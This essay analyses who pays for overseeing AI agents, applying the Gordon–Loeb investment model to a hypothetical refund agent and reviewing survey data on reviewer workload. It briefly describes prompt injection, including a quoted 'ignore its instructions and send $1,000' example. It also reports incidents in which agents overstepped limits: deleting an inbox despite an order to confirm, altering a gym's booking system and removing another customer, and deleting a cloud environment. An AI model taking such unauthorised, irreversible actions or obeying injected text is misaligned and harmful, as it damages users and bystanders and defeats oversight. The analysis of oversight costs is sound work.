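# Who pays for overseeing AI agents when those who deploy them do not bear the risk

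## Who deploys AI agents, who checks them and who bears the losses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools and accounts, such as changing code or issuing refunds. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers, approve purchases and run routine office work. Agents can make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so a company that runs one also has to pay for oversight, the work of keeping the agent within bounds. The team that decides to use an agent usually collects the savings, but much of the oversight and many of the losses when oversight fails fall to other people. Since about 2000, a small field called the economics of information security has studied how this kind of split between costs and benefits affects protection.

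### What an agent does

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It instead lists common features of agents, including some independent planning and actions over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. IMDA updated the guidance in May 2026 and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), added case studies from companies. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes agents by their control of the workflow, which excludes a simple chatbot that uses a language model to compose replies.

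OpenAI describes an AI agent as having three components: a model, tools and instructions. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a parcel never arrived. The model reads the message and the shop's instructions, then calls a tool to look up the order. Depending on the result, it either calls another tool to start a refund or hands the conversation to a member of staff. The model keeps calling tools and reading the results until it gives a final answer or reaches a preset limit. OpenAI recommends agents for jobs such as refund approval, which involve exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly.

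Whether an AI system can act or only answer questions matters a good deal for losses. According to Fortune, Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. An agent that made the same error and had a refund tool could have paid out the money before anyone at the airline noticed.

### What oversight consists of

Oversight covers review before launch, limits on access, monitoring, human approval, audit and incident response. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend dozens of practices in these areas. Some take staff time, some use computing power, and some cause delays, which are easy to overlook because they aren't invoiced.

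Review before launch means testing the agent where it can do no harm. Staff list the ways an attacker might get in (threat modelling), then attack the agent themselves (red teaming). IMDA also wants tests of whether the agent follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. This work takes skilled people hours and delays the launch. The six agencies recommend repeating evaluations throughout an agent's life and widening its access in stages.

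Limits on access are cheaper to run. The refund agent might be able to read order records but not change a customer's bank details, and might refund only to the original card, up to a cap. Engineers set this up once and then maintain it. But every refund above the cap goes back to a human, so tight limits reduce the saving that justified the agent. The agencies illustrate the temptation to loosen them with an invented firm that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over one minor tool then gains all that access and approves payments without triggering an alert.

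Monitoring uses computing and storage. Agents produce long, repetitive records of their steps, and the agencies warn that useful signals are hard to extract from them. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, which means paying for another model run each time, and someone still has to read the alerts.

Human approval most directly reduces the savings from using an agent, since a person has to look at the case and the customer has to wait. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval beforehand, but it also calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. People who approve requests all day get tired of them and come to trust a system that has usually been right, which is known as automation bias. IMDA therefore advises training the approvers and auditing their approvals. OpenAI proposes rating each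 tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and pausing only the risky actions.

In an audit, staff, preferably from outside the team being audited, sample past refunds and check whether they were correct and whether the agent has gathered permissions it should not have. This does not delay the customer, but it takes staff time.

Incident response means stopping the agent, withdrawing its credentials, finding out what happened and repairing the damage. Plans and rehearsals cost money in advance, and the other costs come all at once when an incident occurs. The six agencies point out that when several AI agents have each handled part of a payment, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

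### A refund agent, from launch to loss

The deploying unit is the team or business unit that decides to use an agent and gets the benefit. For example, a retailer's customer-service unit might deploy an agent that can issue refunds. Its staff then spend fewer hours on routine claims, its queue shortens, and the saving shows up in its own budget and performance targets.

Checking is spread more widely. IMDA outlines how a firm might divide the work: leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, cyber security teams set baseline protections and carry out red teaming, and users follow the rules and report faults. This division is sensible, but it doesn't allocate budgets. In 2026 the consultancy Deloitte recommended that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, and said the security chief should not own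 the business outcome by default. At the retailer, the head of customer service would be the natural business owner. A firm can easily name all three owners without deciding whether the business owner's budget also takes the losses.

Suppose a fraudster finds wording that gets the retailer's agent to issue refunds. Security people call this technique prompt injection. OpenAI's guide includes a crude example, a message telling the system to ignore its instructions and send $1,000 to the writer's account. At the retailer, a subtler version works for some weeks before the finance department notices that refunds no longer match returned goods. Everyone who loses by the fraud is a risk bearer, meaning anyone inside or outside the firm who suffers the loss if the agent goes wrong.

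| Who | What the refund agent brings them | What the fraud costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service unit | Fewer staff hours, shorter queues | Some complaints and embarrassment; the stolen money only if the firm's rules charge it to the unit |
| Finance and engineering | Little | Days spent correcting accounts and repairing systems |
| Central security and legal teams | More agents to review | The investigation, advice on claims, other work postponed |
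| Shareholders | The saving, as profit | The stolen money, legal costs, perhaps a lower share price |
| Customers | Faster refunds | Honest claims refused or delayed after the firm tightens its rules; possibly exposed account data |
| Outsiders | Nothing | For example, the trouble of clearing their names if the fraudster used stolen identities |

The unit bears some of the loss, since its manager may have a difficult quarter and a bad enough incident could end a career. But most of the loss falls on the parties in the other rows.

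Evidence for the lower rows varies in quality. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) cites research by Acquisti, Friedman and Telang that found a statistically significant fall in share prices after companies reported privacy breaches. This supports counting shareholders among the risk bearers, but only for incidents that become public, and Moore adds that companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet. A modest refund fraud would probably go unnoticed among ordinary operating losses.

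The six agencies describe a risk to customers in a scenario close to the retailer's. A firm connects a third-party scheduling component to its support agent without properly reviewing the component's access. An attacker takes over the component, then uses it to reach other agents that handle billing and refunds, gaining access to private data and manipulating payments. The scenario is invented, so it shows how such losses could happen but not how often they do.

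Real cases exist, but most are small or thinly documented. According to a Financial Times report retold by the accountants' body ICAEW, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business let an AI coding agent try to fix a problem on its own, and the agent disrupted a cost-exploration service that other people used.

A clear but minor example of a loss to a stranger comes from an ABC News report that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to in August 2026. A person had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. That customer had not chosen the assistant, had no dealings with its user and was in no position to supervise it. Agents with authority across many systems can cause such losses on a larger scale.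 *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI deployment, counts customers, business partners and critical infrastructure among those a breach can reach.

### Expected loss, externality, moral hazard and liability

The retailer cannot know in advance whether the fraud will happen, so it has to consider the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss times its size. IMDA similarly describes risk in terms of likelihood and impact, and the refund agent closely fits its list of aggravating factors. Payments are hard to reverse, which raises the impact. The agent reads text written by strangers, which raises the likelihood of an attack. It also chooses its own steps, which makes it less predictable.

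Oversight lowers the expected loss but does not bring it to zero. IMDA tells organisations to judge whether the residual loss, which remains after the firm has paid for oversight, is tolerable. Moore says that perfect security would be undesirable even if it were possible, because the last bit of protection costs more than it saves. A shop could, for example, end refund fraud by refusing all refunds. So a loss alone does not prove that anyone underfunded oversight. Oversight is underfunded when more of it would have cost less than the losses it would have prevented, counting everybody's losses.

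The customer-service unit may well leave some of them out. An externality is a cost of one party's decision that falls on another who had no say in it. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares insecure computers to air pollution and traffic congestion, because people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. At the retailer, the finance team's lost days are an externality of the unit's decision, but the firm as a whole pays for them, so its directors have a motive and the authority to correct the problem. They have less motive when the loss falls on the stranger whose identity was stolen, since it may never reach the firm's accounts.

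Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss and cannot see how much care was taken. The usual example, which Anderson and Moore also give, is a policyholder who becomes reckless because the insurer cannot watch. In the refund case, the unit might promise to check a sample of refunds every week, but the security team sees a completed form and not whether the checker spent an hour on the sample or four minutes. If the firm could see how much care was taken, it could order more. An externality can occur even when nothing is hidden, as when a factory pollutes a river in full view of everyone downstream.

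Liability is the duty to pay for a loss, set by law, contract or a firm's own rules. All three may apply to a single bad refund. The law may require the retailer to compensate a customer, a contract may let the retailer recover part of that from the company that supplied the agent, and an internal rule may or may not charge the rest to customer service. Moore notes that the law can make employers liable for what their employees do, which gives employers a reason to supervise. Anderson and Moore write that legal theorists have long held that liability belongs with whoever can best manage the risk. For the refund agent, that is largely customer service, which chose the task and can ask for a lower cap or a slower launch. But the security team knows more about attacks and the supplier knows more about the model, so the principle does not always identify a single party.

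### Anderson's thesis

The idea that connects all this comes from Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that bad incentives make systems insecure at least as much as technical weaknesses do. A common view at the time was that better access controls, encryption and testing tools would solve the problem. Anderson wrote that "problems may be expected" where the party in a position to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

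The paper's best-known evidence is cash-machine fraud, whose pattern differed between countries depending on whether the bank or the customer was liable. Anderson also cited medical payment systems, which insurers paid for and which failed to protect patients' privacy whenever it conflicted with the insurers' wish for information. Digital signature laws moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built and relied on the system to the person whose signature was forged. Anderson borrowed an observation from the economist Hal Varian that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on software to keep viruses out but be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop the same machine from taking part in an attack on Amazon.

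Anderson thought that passing risk to others was often rational for the people doing it, which is why urging them to stop does little good. The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. A customer service manager has little reason to give up part of a real saving to prevent a loss that would mostly appear in someone else's accounts.

The argument has a gap, however, because most of Anderson's cases involve conflicts between organisations, or between an organisation and its customers, whereas the retailer's units share an employer who can give them orders. Anderson discussed behaviour inside firms only briefly, writing that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate because a famous supplier's name protects them from dismissal if things go wrong. Anderson added that share options do not seem to have made security managers prudent, but offered no measurements of this and suggested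 it as a topic for a doctoral thesis.

Sound incentives do not guarantee a good result either. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, described how an agent began deleting the contents of Yue's inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Yue had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but the real one was much larger, and the agent lost the instruction while working through it. Yue had set up the agent and stood to lose the emails, so had good reason to be careful, but still had to switch off the computer to stop it.

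## How much oversight a unit buys when it bears part of the loss

Anderson's argument predicts that a customer-service unit which escapes most of the loss will buy too little oversight, but it gives no amounts. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, provided a way to calculate them in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which analyzes how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. They noted that the same reasoning could help with other assets, and it applies to a refund agent with little change.

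### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model covers one threat over one period, say a year. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing to the protection it already has. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The expected loss is v times L.

Suppose the retailer is sure that someone will try to trick its refund agent this year. The attempt would succeed one time in five, and a success would cost the firm $5 million. Then v is 0.2, L is $5 million and the expected loss is $1 million. (All the figures for the refund agent are hypothetical.)

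The firm can spend an amount z on extra oversight, after which an attack succeeds with probability S(z). Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers S(z), but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. For the refund agent, take

S(z) = 0.2 / (1 + 0.0001z),

which belongs to one of the two families of formulas they studied. The first $10,000 halves the probability of a successful fraud, from 20% to 10%. Halving it again takes another $20,000, and the halving after that takes $40,000. Oversight would behave roughly like this if a firm bought the best-value measures first. A cap on refunds costs little and stops a lot, whereas paying someone to reread every conversation costs a great deal and catches the few frauds that are left.

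The firm wants to minimize the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss, z + S(z)·L. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains how to do this without calculus, by checking whether each additional block of spending saves more than it costs. The retailer's first $10,000 cuts its expected loss from $1 million to $500,000. The second $10,000 saves about $167,000 and the third about $83,000. The ninth still saves about $11,100, but a tenth would save only about $9,100, so the retailer should stop at $90,000.

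In Gordon and Loeb's notation, the rule is −S′(z)·L = 1, meaning that the last dollar spent saves one dollar of expected loss. For the refund agent, this is 100/(1 + 0.0001z)² = 1, which again gives z = $90,000. Fraud then has a 2% chance of succeeding, the residual loss is $100,000, and the retailer's total cost is $190,000.

### A unit that bears a quarter of the loss

Gordon and Loeb's firm is a single decision-maker that suffers the whole loss. They list among the limits of their work that they did not model conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of security. The retailer has a conflict of much the same kind, between customer service and everyone else, and one extra term is enough to describe it. Let s be the borne share, the fraction of the agent's expected loss that falls on the deploying unit. The unit pays for the oversight and cares about only its own part of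 the loss, so it minimises

z + s·S(z)·L.

A unit that bears a share s of the loss spends on oversight until −S′(z)·L = 1/s. With a 25% share, it stops when the last dollar saves four dollars of loss, because it gets only one of the four. For the refund agent, this gives z = 10,000 × (10√s − 1), and the unit spends nothing if s is 1% or less.

| Borne share s | Unit spends on oversight | Residual loss | Cost to the unit | Cost to the whole firm |
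|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $90,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| 25% | $40,000 | $200,000 | $90,000 | $240,000 |
| 4% | $10,000 | $500,000 | $30,000 | $510,000 |
| 1% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

The unit's cost is its spending on oversight plus its share of the residual loss. The firm's cost is that spending plus all of the residual loss, assuming for now that none of it falls on outsiders.

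The unit with a 25% share acts rationally when it stops at four $10,000 blocks of oversight. A fifth would cut the firm's expected loss by about $33,000, but the unit's share of that is about $8,300, less than the block costs. If its manager spent the full $90,000 on oversight, the unit's total cost, including its share of the expected loss, would rise from $90,000 to $115,000. But stopping at four blocks costs the firm $50,000 more overall, because another $50,000 of oversight would have removed $100,000 of expected loss.

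The shortfall here involves no moral hazard, since the directors could know everything the manager knows. They could then order the unit to spend $90,000, or impose a risk charge equal to the expected loss it leaves to others, which would lead it to choose $90,000 on its own.

The firm loses the most when s is small. A unit that bears half the loss spends about $61,000 on oversight, which leaves the firm only about $12,000 worse off than it could be. That shortfall is $320,000 when the unit bears 4% of the loss and $810,000 when it bears 1%. A firm can therefore recover most of the money by raising a unit's share from 1% to 25%, without making it bear the whole loss.

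Set-up costs further weaken the incentive for units with small shares. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm can raise spending a dollar at a time, but a monitoring system has to be built before it catches anything. Suppose any useful oversight of the refund agent first requires $15,000 of engineering. The unit with a 4% share gained only $10,000 from buying oversight, so it now buys none, and the firm's expected cost rises from $510,000 to $1 million. The unit with a 25% share gained $160,000, so it still buys as much as before.

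The share s is hard to estimate for a real unit. An accountant could trace which budget absorbs the loss from a refund fraud, but a manager who expects to be sacked after a big one will act as if s were higher. Gordon and Loeb also assume a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 2% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000. They say this assumption is unrealistic for catastrophic losses, and that a more cautious decision-maker would spend more.

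### Adding losses outside the firm

Some of the harm from a refund fraud may fall on customers and strangers. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to cover such losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes how the extension divides the loss from a breach into a private part, which the firm suffers, and an externality, which others suffer. The best spending for society follows from the same rule as before, applied to the sum of the two parts.

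Suppose a successful fraud costs outsiders $2.2 million on top of the retailer's $5 million. The expected loss rises by $440,000, to $1.44 million, and the best spending on oversight rises from $90,000 to $110,000. A retailer that ignores the outsiders' losses stays at $90,000. Like its own customer-service unit, it counts only the share of the loss it bears, which here is about 69%.

The 2015 result is that counting externalities raises the best spending by at most 37% of the expected externality. In the example, that limit is about $162,000, but the actual increase is $20,000, less than 5% of the externality. Strictly, the 37% applies to the upper limit on spending, and the best amount can rise slightly faster when a firm starts from almost nothing. With the refund agent's S(z), a firm that expects to lose $10,000 itself should spend nothing. If outsiders expect to lose another $12,500,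 the best spending becomes $5,000, which is 40% of the externality.

A large harm to outsiders does not necessarily justify a large increase in oversight, because the increase should depend on how much of that harm the next dollar would prevent. A firm that already spends sensibly to protect itself has usually bought the cheap measures that also protect outsiders. A firm that has bought no oversight has not, so its next dollar may prevent much more harm.

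### The 37% ceiling

The 37% figure comes from the best-known result in Gordon and Loeb's 2002 paper. For both families of formulas they studied, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (1/e, where e ≈ 2.718). Often it is far lower. For the type of formula used for the refund agent, the maximum is 25%, and the $90,000 in the example is 9% of $1 million.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proves that the ceiling holds for a much wider class of cases. It holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it (S is log-convex in z). This condition is met, for instance, when protections work independently and the firm buys the best-value ones first. If a refund cap stops half of all attempts and an independent second check stops half of the rest, a quarter get through.

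To prove the bound, let R be the expected loss remaining at the best stopping point, and let z be the amount spent on oversight. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so by compounding, the original expected loss must have been at least R·e^(z/R). Therefore z is at most a fraction (z/R)·e^(−z/R) of the original expected loss, and this fraction peaks at 1/e, when z equals R. If the original expected loss is $1 million, the extreme case is a firm that spends about $368,000 and still expects to lose another $368,000.

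The ceiling does not hold for every formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's basic assumptions, a question they left open. Willemson's 2006 paper *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a counterexample in which complete protection costs b, and the probability of a successful attack is v(1 − z/b)^k for spending z up to b and zero beyond it. With an expected loss of $1 million, a b of $1 million and a k just above 2, the optimal spending is nearly $500,000, which leaves about $250,000 of residual loss. The ceiling fails because each additional dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining loss as spending approaches b.

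Gordon and Loeb's assumptions rule out a probability of exactly zero, but Willemson explained how to reshape the far end of the curve to satisfy them without changing the best level of spending. He also found that without a technical smoothness condition, which he thought unnecessary, the best level of spending can approach 100% of the expected loss.

Oversight of an agent could plausibly resemble Willemson's case. If fraudsters can reach the refund tool by ten known routes, and closing each one costs about the same and removes about a tenth of the original risk, closing the last route removes all the risk that remains. But this is a guess about the shape of S(z), and so is the formula that puts a ceiling on spending. Willemson saw no reason to think any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families matched a real situation.

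*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) nonetheless offers the ceiling as practical advice for AI agents. It recommends that a firm spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling agents, including human review, automatic shut-offs and record-keeping, and calls spending more "over-insuring". That is too firm, given the counterexample and the set-up costs, which come on top of the ceiling even in Gordon and Loeb's own analysis. The limit also depends heavily on whose harm is counted. A unit that bears 1% of the loss and applies the rule only to its own share would spend at most about $3,700 on controlling an agent that puts $1 million at risk.

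### Unknown probabilities

The refund example supplies values for v, L and S(z) that no manager has. Gordon and Loeb said in 2002 that there was no simple procedure for finding the probabilities, and finding them for agents is not much easier now. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes rules for turning records of what an agent did into estimates of insurable loss, and calls a way to measure and price such losses "the missing piece". Darapaneni and colleagues admit that nobody has estimated the harm per unreviewed action, or how far errors spread, in a real deployment.

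The formula uses only the product of s and the expected loss, so underestimating the loss reduces spending just as bearing a smaller share of it does. A unit that bears the whole loss but thinks fraud is a quarter as likely as it is will spend $40,000, the same as a unit that has the right probability and bears a quarter of the loss. A unit that makes the same underestimate and also bears only a quarter of the loss spends $15,000. A unit that bears the whole loss but thinks fraud is four times as likely as it is spends $190,000. This leaves the firm $50,000 worse off than a correct estimate would, the same loss as from the fourfold underestimate.

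An investigator who finds thin oversight therefore can't infer from the budget alone that the unit was passing risk to others. The managers may have been optimistic, or the oversight may have been expensive to put in place. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm that inherits weak governance can pay to repair it, but the cost rises faster than the size of the repair, and the most profitable choice can be to leave some of the weakness unrepaired. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar units that bear different shares of the loss, or the same unit before and after its share changed.

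### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb assume that nothing the firm does changes how often it is attacked. But a fraudster who finds wording that tricks a refund agent will use it again, and may sell it.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) accounts for part of this. In the model, each attack raises the likelihood of another, an effect that fades over time. Defences also lose value with age, so the firm has to keep spending to maintain the same protection. In their simulations, a firm that raises its spending after an attack does significantly better than one that fixes its budget in advance. For the retailer, this would favour holding money back for a bad month over setting an annual allocation. However, the model still assumes that attackers do not react to the defence and, because public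 data on losses is lacking, that attacks in a cluster do no more damage than others.

Attackers who notice a firm's protection could make oversight worth more or less than the 2002 model implies. It is worth more if good protection deters them, as in an earlier model by Kanta Matsuura in which spending lowers both the chance of an attack and its chance of success. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, extend that model to a Japanese scheme that will publish companies' security ratings, reasoning that attackers may skip a firm with a high rating.

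Attackers may instead study the controls and work around them, so that each dollar spent on oversight achieves less. If each dollar were half as effective for the refund agent, a unit bearing the whole loss should raise its spending from $90,000 to about $121,000. A unit bearing 4% of the loss would cut its spending from $10,000 to about $8,300, because each dollar would prevent less loss and others would still bear most of it.

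### How far to let agents act, and whether to run them

A single sum z also hides a choice that every deploying unit makes, which is how much the agent may do without a person looking. Darapaneni and colleagues write down a simple version. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action when errors do not spread. The average cost per action is

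c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa),

where β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Take a review cost of $1 per refund, an expected harm of 80 cents and a β of 1.5. If the decision-maker bears everything, the cheapest choice is to let about 8% of refunds through unreviewed.

If the decision belongs to a unit that pays for the reviews and bears a quarter of the harm, h is 20 cents to the unit. Its cheapest choice is then to review nothing, rather than just to review less. Each refund costs the unit 50 cents and the firm $2, about twice what the firm would pay with the right amount of review.

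The 2002 model also assumes that the firm already has the thing it is protecting, such as a customer list. But a firm can choose whether to run refund agents and how many. In some models, including the one in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms choose both how many agents to run and how much to check them, given the liability they face.

Suppose the refund agent saves $150,000 a year in staff time, all of it credited to customer service. If the unit bears 25% of the losses, its cost is $90,000, so it launches the agent and reports a gain of $60,000. The firm's cost is $240,000, so the firm loses $90,000 a year. Ordering the unit to spend the full $90,000 on oversight would still leave the firm losing $40,000 a year, so it would do better to leave refunds to its staff.

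## Review work that lands on people outside the deploying unit

The calculations so far assumed that customer service pays for all the oversight of its refund agent. In practice, the retailer's security and legal teams also check the agent before launch and whenever its instructions or tools change. Unless the firm bills customer service for their hours, the unit gets these reviews free and has little reason to ask whether the reviewers have time for them.

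### Reviewers' time as a shared resource

Suppose the retailer also runs 20 smaller agents in various units, and its central reviewers, who cost $200,000 a year, divide their time evenly among them. Each agent gets $10,000 of review a year. Without review, the firm would expect to lose $100,000 a year on each agent, and z dollars of review reduce this to 100,000 / (1 + 0.0001z), so the firm expects to lose $50,000 a year on each.

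A unit now launches a twenty-first agent, which saves $60,000 a year in staff time. The reviewers have no more hours than before, so each agent gets about $9,500 of review, and its expected loss rises to about $51,200. The new agent's saving exceeds its expected loss by about $8,800. But expected losses on the 20 older agents rise by about $1,200 each, or $24,400 in all, which leaves the firm about $15,600 worse off.

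Making the unit bear a larger share of its own agent's losses would not prevent this. Even if it bore all of them, it would still come out $8,800 ahead and launch, because the extra $24,400 comes from other units' agents.

The new agent could still be a good idea. If the retailer hired more reviewers as it added agents, it could spend the best amount on reviewing each agent, about $21,600. Review and residual loss would then cost about $53,200 per agent, less than the $60,000 saving. But the unit has no reason to pay for another reviewer, and the head of security, who would have to fund one, does not receive the saving.

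The queue does place some burden on the deploying unit, which loses three weeks of savings if its agent waits three weeks for approval. But joining the queue also lengthens the wait for every unit behind it, and the deploying unit does not take that delay into account. Reviewers can shorten the queue by checking less, but that also reduces protection.

Complaints that security work takes up other people's time without anyone counting it predate AI agents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who write security advice treat the effort of following it as free. At twice the US minimum wage, one hour from each of the 180 million American adults then online was worth $2.6 billion. Herley compared the advice-givers to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each piece of advice may do some good, but together they demand more effort than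 any user can give.

Herley's main example was the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year, and Herley assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering, an average of 2.2 minutes a year per user. Inspecting addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Banks absorbed most of the stolen money, so users had even less reason to inspect addresses. Herley concluded that ignoring the advice was rational.

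A reviewer at the retailer can't openly refuse to review, but can review less carefully. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) helps explain when people do this. The researchers interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the personal drawbacks and benefits of complying, along with the perceived benefit to their employer. The researchers found that people comply up to a threshold and less after that. They called this limited willingness the compliance budget and advised managers to manage it like a financial budget.

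By the same reasoning, every unit at the retailer draws on the same reviewers' patience. A reviewer who has spent the morning approving access requests for a marketing agent may only skim the refund agent's new instructions in the afternoon, though customer service did nothing to cause that. This extends the 2008 work, which studied employees' own compliance rather than their review of what others had made, and its seventeen interviews can't show how quickly attention runs out.

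### Longer queues and thinner checks

The best measurements of review queues come from software development. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and then accepts, rejects or sends back. AI agents have made changes much easier to write, but someone still has to read them.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 others at one large software company in July and August 2026. In the survey, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. For 47%, it had become more common to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while for 19% it had become less common. Almost half said they more often encountered authors who could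 not explain their own changes. One interviewee, who had tried to coach an author's AI tool through a fix, complained of "zero responsibility on the authors".

Developers said that pull requests now less often lacked a description with the context they needed, but they reported no clear change in how often authors left problems they should have caught themselves.

Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and those most fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Each question comparing the present with the past went to only a few hundred people, who had to rely on memory. Code reviewers also often sit on the same team as the person whose code they review and get their own changes reviewed in return, so the unit bears part of the burden. A security team that reviews every unit's agents gets no such help in return.

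How much work a reviewer has to do depends on what the author does first. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Most were willing to review an AI-written change if it came with a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. Rahman and colleagues call the work that reviewers take on when these things are missing "reviewability debt". The retailer could likewise require customer service to test a new version of the refund agent and write down the results before security looks at it. That would shift hours of work back to customer service without any billing.

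Records of what reviewers did are harder to interpret than surveys. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which suggests a growing queue. In the same projects, approval rates for human-written changes fell. Reviewers may have learned which agents deserved trust, but rising approvals, fewer comments and longer waits together look more like people hurrying through a backlog.

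By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted agent-written changes in public projects that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, much the same as for human-written changes. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their results reverse with a defensible change of method. If the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, agents' changes get more independent review than people's do, and if not, they get less. The stricter count, which excludes that developer, is the relevant one for measuring the review work that falls on other people, since developers who check their own agent's output impose no work on anyone else.

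A few heavy users may account for much of the strain on reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. As signs of AI use grew, human reviewers commented less per line and reviewed a smaller share of changes. AI-written changes got less review than others, but this gap vanished when each contributor, rather than each change, counted equally. We would expect this if the most prolific contributors submitted far more than anyone could read, though public code is only a rough guide to what happens inside firms.

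### Approval and accountability in large firms

For agents outside software, the evidence consists mostly of surveys, including two large ones by IBM. The first, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports its oversight figures. Only 38% of the organisations required IT approval before deploying AI, down from 45% a year earlier. The share without governance to manage AI or detect "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without permission, rose from 63% to 68%. Only 19% coordinated the work of their governance and security teams.

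Dropping the approval step shortens the queue for the deploying unit and saves IT staff some work, but it may leave those staff with an incident to investigate later. Shadow AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

The fall from 45% to 38% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each year's report covers only organisations that had breaches that year, so the change may reflect a different mix of firms, and the data can't show whether approval prevents breaches. The question also covered all AI, including systems that only answer questions. A firm without central approval may have moved that job to its units.

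The other IBM study surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives. Davison (2026), in *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*, reports that two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said their firms held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. About 70% of the executives said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track it, and 80% said the push for AI came from the chief executive. In Anderson's cases, the parties who could protect a system did not suffer when it failed. These executives describe the opposite position, answering for failures they have only a limited ability to prevent.

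Their organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the previous year. IBM counted any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct, so a wrong refund by an agent and a leak of customer data would each count as one. Roughly nine incidents per organisation (about 17%) took more than four hours to contain. Nobody can say whether 54 is a lot without knowing how many agents the organisations ran or how many actions those agents took. A human customer-service team probably makes more than 54 mistakes a year that someone has to correct.

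The executives also had an incentive to describe other departments as careless, and IBM did not report those departments' views. IBM sells software and consulting for AI governance and security. It credits organisations that build controls into their AI systems with 25% fewer incidents and 18% higher operating margins, but profitable, well-run firms may simply be better at controls. IBM's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt that buying controls raises profits, but a weaker reason to dismiss the executives' complaint about accountability, which fits what developers at a different company told Newman and colleagues.

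### The Amazon outages

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon had several outages that journalists linked to its use of AI coding tools. Amazon disputes much of their account, including the claim that AI was to blame.

The first, in mid-December, disrupted the cloud business's cost-exploration service, as mentioned earlier. According to GeekWire's summary, four people told the Financial Times that Amazon's own agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

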